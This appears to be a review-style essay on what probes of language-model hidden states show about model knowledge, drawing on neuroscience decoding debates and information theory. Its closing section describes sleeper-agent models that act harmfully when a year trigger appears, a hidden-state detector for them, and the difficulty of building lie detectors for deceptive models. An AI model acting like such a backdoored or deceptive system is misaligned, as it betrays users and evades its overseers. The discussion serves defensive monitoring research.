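Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticize what they call the *decoder's dictum*, which treats the ability to decode information from neural activity as strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They find this inference in both experiments and reviews by leading figures in brain decoding.

The reasoning behind the dictum is that a brain has to decode its own signals, and a neuron does this roughly by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear classifier does the same, so whatever it finds should be available to the brain. Neuroscientists already reject this inference for nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that no later stage of the brain could. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are also "greedy", because they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

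Functional MRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In the human visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same tilt form columns on a scale of about 2 millimeters, and a typical voxel is wider than that. Yet classifiers can decode the tilt of a grating from voxels. The signal may come from uneven sampling of the columns, from the way the visual field maps onto the cortex, or from responses to the edges of the stimulus. A classifier could succeed with any of these, so its accuracy doesn't show which signal it uses. In one study, classifiers identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from the human counterpart of MT, although MT is specialized for motion.

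Some of this criticism doesn't apply to language models, because a probe reads exactly the numbers that the next layer receives, whereas a voxel pools the activity of many neurons. But a probe can still use information that the model doesn't, because it can combine thousands of coordinates in a way that no later layer does.

Ritchie and colleagues propose repairing the inference by tying the decoded activity to behavior in more detail than right or wrong answers. If people decide by comparing a signal with a threshold, they should respond more slowly when the signal is close to it. Carlson and Ritchie found that people did categorize objects faster when the brain activity for those objects lay farther from the decoder's boundary. Another approach is to test whether objects that look more alike to people also evoke more similar brain responses.

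The repair strengthens the evidence but doesn't solve a problem that Ritchie and colleagues raise about simpler comparisons with behavior. A brain area may carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. For instance, a blurry photograph could slow the response and also weaken the signal in an area that plays no part in the decision. They acknowledge that these results don't settle what the brain represents.

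Requiring a probe to match behavior is also awkward when studying the decoder-behavior gap, since the gap consists of information that behavior doesn't show. Reaction time isn't useful for language models, because a model takes about as long to answer an easy yes-or-no question as a hard one of the same length. Researchers could instead test whether the logit margin between YES and NO grows with distance from the probe's boundary. This test would work even for a model that always answers YES.

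### From an effect to an explanation

An intervention can rule out a common cause, but Hu and colleagues argue that this is only one step toward an explanation. They propose asking, in turn, which level to study (neurons, features or circuits), whether the model uses the information there, what the component does, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks. They add that the answer at every step depends partly on how it is measured.

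A change in behavior after a component is disrupted doesn't establish what that component does. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Silencing the region also disturbs other circuits that receive its signals, so the immediate effect is larger than the region's own contribution. Similarly, later parts of a language model can partly compensate for an attention head that has been removed.

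### Information relative to a reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise way to describe what a probe measures. In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a reader with ordinary computing power can extract almost none of that information. The paper therefore defines information relative to a set of prediction rules, *V*, that a reader is allowed to use.

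Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value of −log₂(probability given to the true answer Y) that any rule in V can achieve after seeing the state X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest value without seeing X. The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The reader must be free to ignore X, so the result can't be negative. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives mutual information, the standard measure. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, as it does when someone decrypts a message.

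The logic task of Villuri and colleagues shows how strongly usable information depends on V. The table gives the usable information about validity in their smallest model, assuming the signals are normally distributed with the reported d-primes.

| Reader | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Someone who sees only the answer, which is always YES | 0 bits |
| The model's own logit margin, with a fitted scale and threshold | 0.39 bits |
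| A linear probe | 0.57 bits |
| A reader with no restrictions | 1 bit |

The model is the same in every row. The last row assumes that the model's state preserves the content of the prompt, which determines the correct answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes the general point that, under a mild assumption, a language model's word vectors contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. With an unrestricted reader, probing a model for a property is no different from learning the task. Such a reader would be perfectly accurate on any model that preserved the text, even if the model had done little to work out the answer.

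A study therefore has to justify its choice of decoder. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares two at every layer, a trained linear probe and the model's own unembedding matrix, and calls their scores "decodable" and "used" information. "Used" is too strong for the middle layers because the unembedding matrix fits the final layer, and earlier layers may hold the same information along other directions that later layers convert into the final layer's format.

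### Criteria for representation and belief

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries *information* about the property, if the model *uses* that information for its task, and if the pattern could *misrepresent* the property. Carrying information isn't enough, because a representation can be wrong. Smoke, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it.

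A successful probe meets the information criterion. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the hidden state so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same output. If the model uses the information, its performance should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to "was" wouldn't be evidence of use, because "was" is also singular.

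To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the model's internal state so that the probe's output moves toward the correct label. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, moving the state toward "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

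This definition fits the decoder-behavior gap poorly. Suppose probes already give the right answer a probability of 80%, but the model gives the wrong one. Changing the state to raise that probability to 99% counts as a correction, and if the model's answer improves, the original state counts as a misrepresentation. It seems more accurate to say that the original state favored the right answer and later layers gave that information too little weight. Reporting the probe's output before the change would distinguish this case from a state that favored the wrong answer.

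*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes claims about representation less general. This narrowness is an advantage when measuring a gap on a particular task. The objection matters more for claims about knowledge, because someone who knows a fact can usually apply it to more than one task.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more generality. A belief-like representation should meet four criteria, each of which is a matter of degree:

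- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things the model should have learned.
- *Coherence*: it treats rephrasings alike and gives a sentence and its negation opposite values.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as a belief, to decide what to write.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it measures what the model knows, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth in a typical set of test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". None of the original sentences contained "not". On negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes' training had included other negated sentences.

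Villuri and colleagues' probe does better. Its AUC was 0.994 for invalid conclusions made by negating valid ones. The probe may have identified some of these from the word "not", but its AUC was still 0.897 for 73 invalid conclusions worded almost exactly like the valid ones. The probe also worked on new logical structures, although nobody has tested it on new topics. Park and colleagues' knowledge probes are weaker on uniformity, since those trained on one benchmark often worked poorly on another.

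### A forgotten name and a phone book

Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still know it. They can reject wrong suggestions, recognize the right one and perhaps remember it an hour later. This fits *dispositionalism*, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view that believing something means having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible situations. Failing to say the name once doesn't remove those dispositions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts this view with *representationalist* theories, which locate beliefs in internal representations and also allow a belief to go unexpressed.

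On either view, a model could know an answer that it never gives. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, which answered YES to everything until the prompt included worked examples, is a good candidate.

The opposing argument is that a reader can get information from something that knows nothing. For example, a phone book contains thousands of numbers, and a photograph's pixels determine whether it shows a dog. Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows something to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the hidden state. By a similar standard, plain text would have knowledge, because the text-only classifier in *Structured but Silent* also got most requests right.

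The person eventually recalls the name themselves, whereas someone always has to look it up in the phone book. This suggests testing whether the model can give or act on the answer after a change that doesn't supply it, such as a new wording, a choice of answers or time to reason. If it can, it is reasonable to call the information knowledge. If only a probe trained on a thousand labels can recover the answer, the model is more like the phone book.

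No sharp line separates prompting from teaching. A model learns very little logic from four examples, but it may learn which convention the researcher wants. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples could bring out an existing ability or create one. A dispositionalist has to decide how much help a model can get before the disposition belongs to the helped model and not the original.

### When the score is too high

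A probe's accuracy shows how well that probe can predict an answer from one of the model's internal states. It overstates what the model knows when the probe learned the task from its training labels, or when it relies on something that only correlates with the answer. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that may be recognizing individual words instead.

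A low chance level can also make a score look more impressive than it is. Karim and colleagues estimated from their probe's accuracy that the hidden state carried around 3.3 bits of information about the right word. But just narrowing the roughly 50 candidates to the two assigned in the prompt provides 4.6 bits, so the estimate doesn't show that the model had linked the right word to its key.

### When the score is too low

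A probe can score poorly because the state contains little information or because the probe reads it badly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a result by Zhu and Rudzicz that separates these causes: a probe's average loss equals the uncertainty in the labels, minus the information in the state, plus the probe's own error. The loss alone isn't enough to determine the size of that error.

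A linear probe can underestimate what a model knows when the information is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the answer is YES when they match. A logistic regression can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the information usable by that probe is zero. A probe that multiplies the coordinates recovers the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) draws this distinction between total and usable information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real case in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

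A probe may also miss what the model knows because it reads the wrong token or too early a layer. Or the model may encode truth along different directions for different kinds of statement, so a probe trained on only one kind could fail on another. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence of this for positive and negative statements about cities.

Too little training data can lower the score just as much. Suppose a hidden state has 4,000 coordinates with equal, independent noise, and the best possible readout has a d-prime of 2. A simple probe estimates the average difference between the two classes and uses it as its weights. Its expected accuracy is approximately:

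| Labeled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 4,000 | 76% |
| 16,000 | 81% |
| Unlimited | 84% |

With 1,000 examples, the probe loses half of its advantage over guessing, although the hidden state is the same. Penalizing large weights can help if the signal lies in a few coordinates, but not if it is spread evenly over all of them.

### What to report beside the probe's score

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing probes with control tasks, using the simplest probe that works, testing causal effects, reporting results for all layers, distinguishing what a model encodes from what it uses, and repeating the analysis with other random seeds and data splits. This is sound advice, but it omits the model's own logit margin. Fitting a threshold to that margin closed most of the gap in Villuri and colleagues' smallest model.

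A fuller report would include these measurements:

| Measurement | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| AUC of the logit margin, and accuracy with a fitted threshold | How much of the gap remains without a probe |
| Probes on the text alone and on another model's states | How much comes from the labels and the question |
| Accuracy on new topics and wordings | Whether the same readout works more widely |
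| Accuracy with different numbers of labels | Whether more data would raise the score |
| The model's accuracy with new wording, examples or reasoning | Whether the model can express the answer itself |
| Effect of changing the probe's signal, compared with a random change | Whether the model uses the signal |

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a more direct way to compare a hidden state with the text than subtracting a text-only probe's score from a hidden-state probe's score. Researchers train one probe on the text features alone and another on the text features and the hidden state together. The second probe's improvement over the first shows what the hidden state adds for that type of probe.

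How a study summarizes a probe's scores also affects its estimate of what the model knows. *LUMOS* measures how much knowledge a model retains by averaging the probe's scores for correct answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo example, that average would be 0.27, although the probe ranked both correct answers above every wrong one. A probe that gave every answer a high score would have a higher average, even though it couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Reporting the scores for wrong answers as well would reveal both problems.

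### Evaluations and monitors

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model has dangerous technical knowledge, and it answers their questions badly. A high probe score is a reason to try harder to elicit the answers, with other prompts, a fitted threshold or fine-tuning, but it doesn't by itself show that a user could obtain them. A low score doesn't rule out the knowledge, because the probe may have missed something that a different prompt would elicit.

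A monitor, by contrast, reads hidden states while a model is running in order to raise an alarm about danger. It only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the danger, whether or not the model uses that signal.

Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and others (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally in one context and harmfully in another. In one example, the trigger was a prompt that gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers took hidden states for questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no, and used the average difference between the yes and no states as a detector. The detector had an AUC above 0.99 for triggered behavior, although its training data included no examples of the trigger or the harmful behavior.

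The researchers attribute this success to a difference so large that many directions in the hidden state would reveal it. A model that became deceptive without that deliberate training might not show such a clear difference.

A monitor with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose its AUC is 0.99, its scores for harmless and dangerous requests follow bell curves of equal width, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million requests, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests would catch about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a second check, but not if it blocks the user. A monitor's evaluation should therefore report hit and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use, on the kind of requests it will receive.

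A lie detector is harder to build because researchers must determine what the model believes. A false statement might be a lie, a mistake or part of a story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that context easily changes a model's beliefs and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell which training examples are lies. Coherence also matters, because a truth probe that fails on negated sentences could classify a model's statement that penguins cannot fly as a lie.
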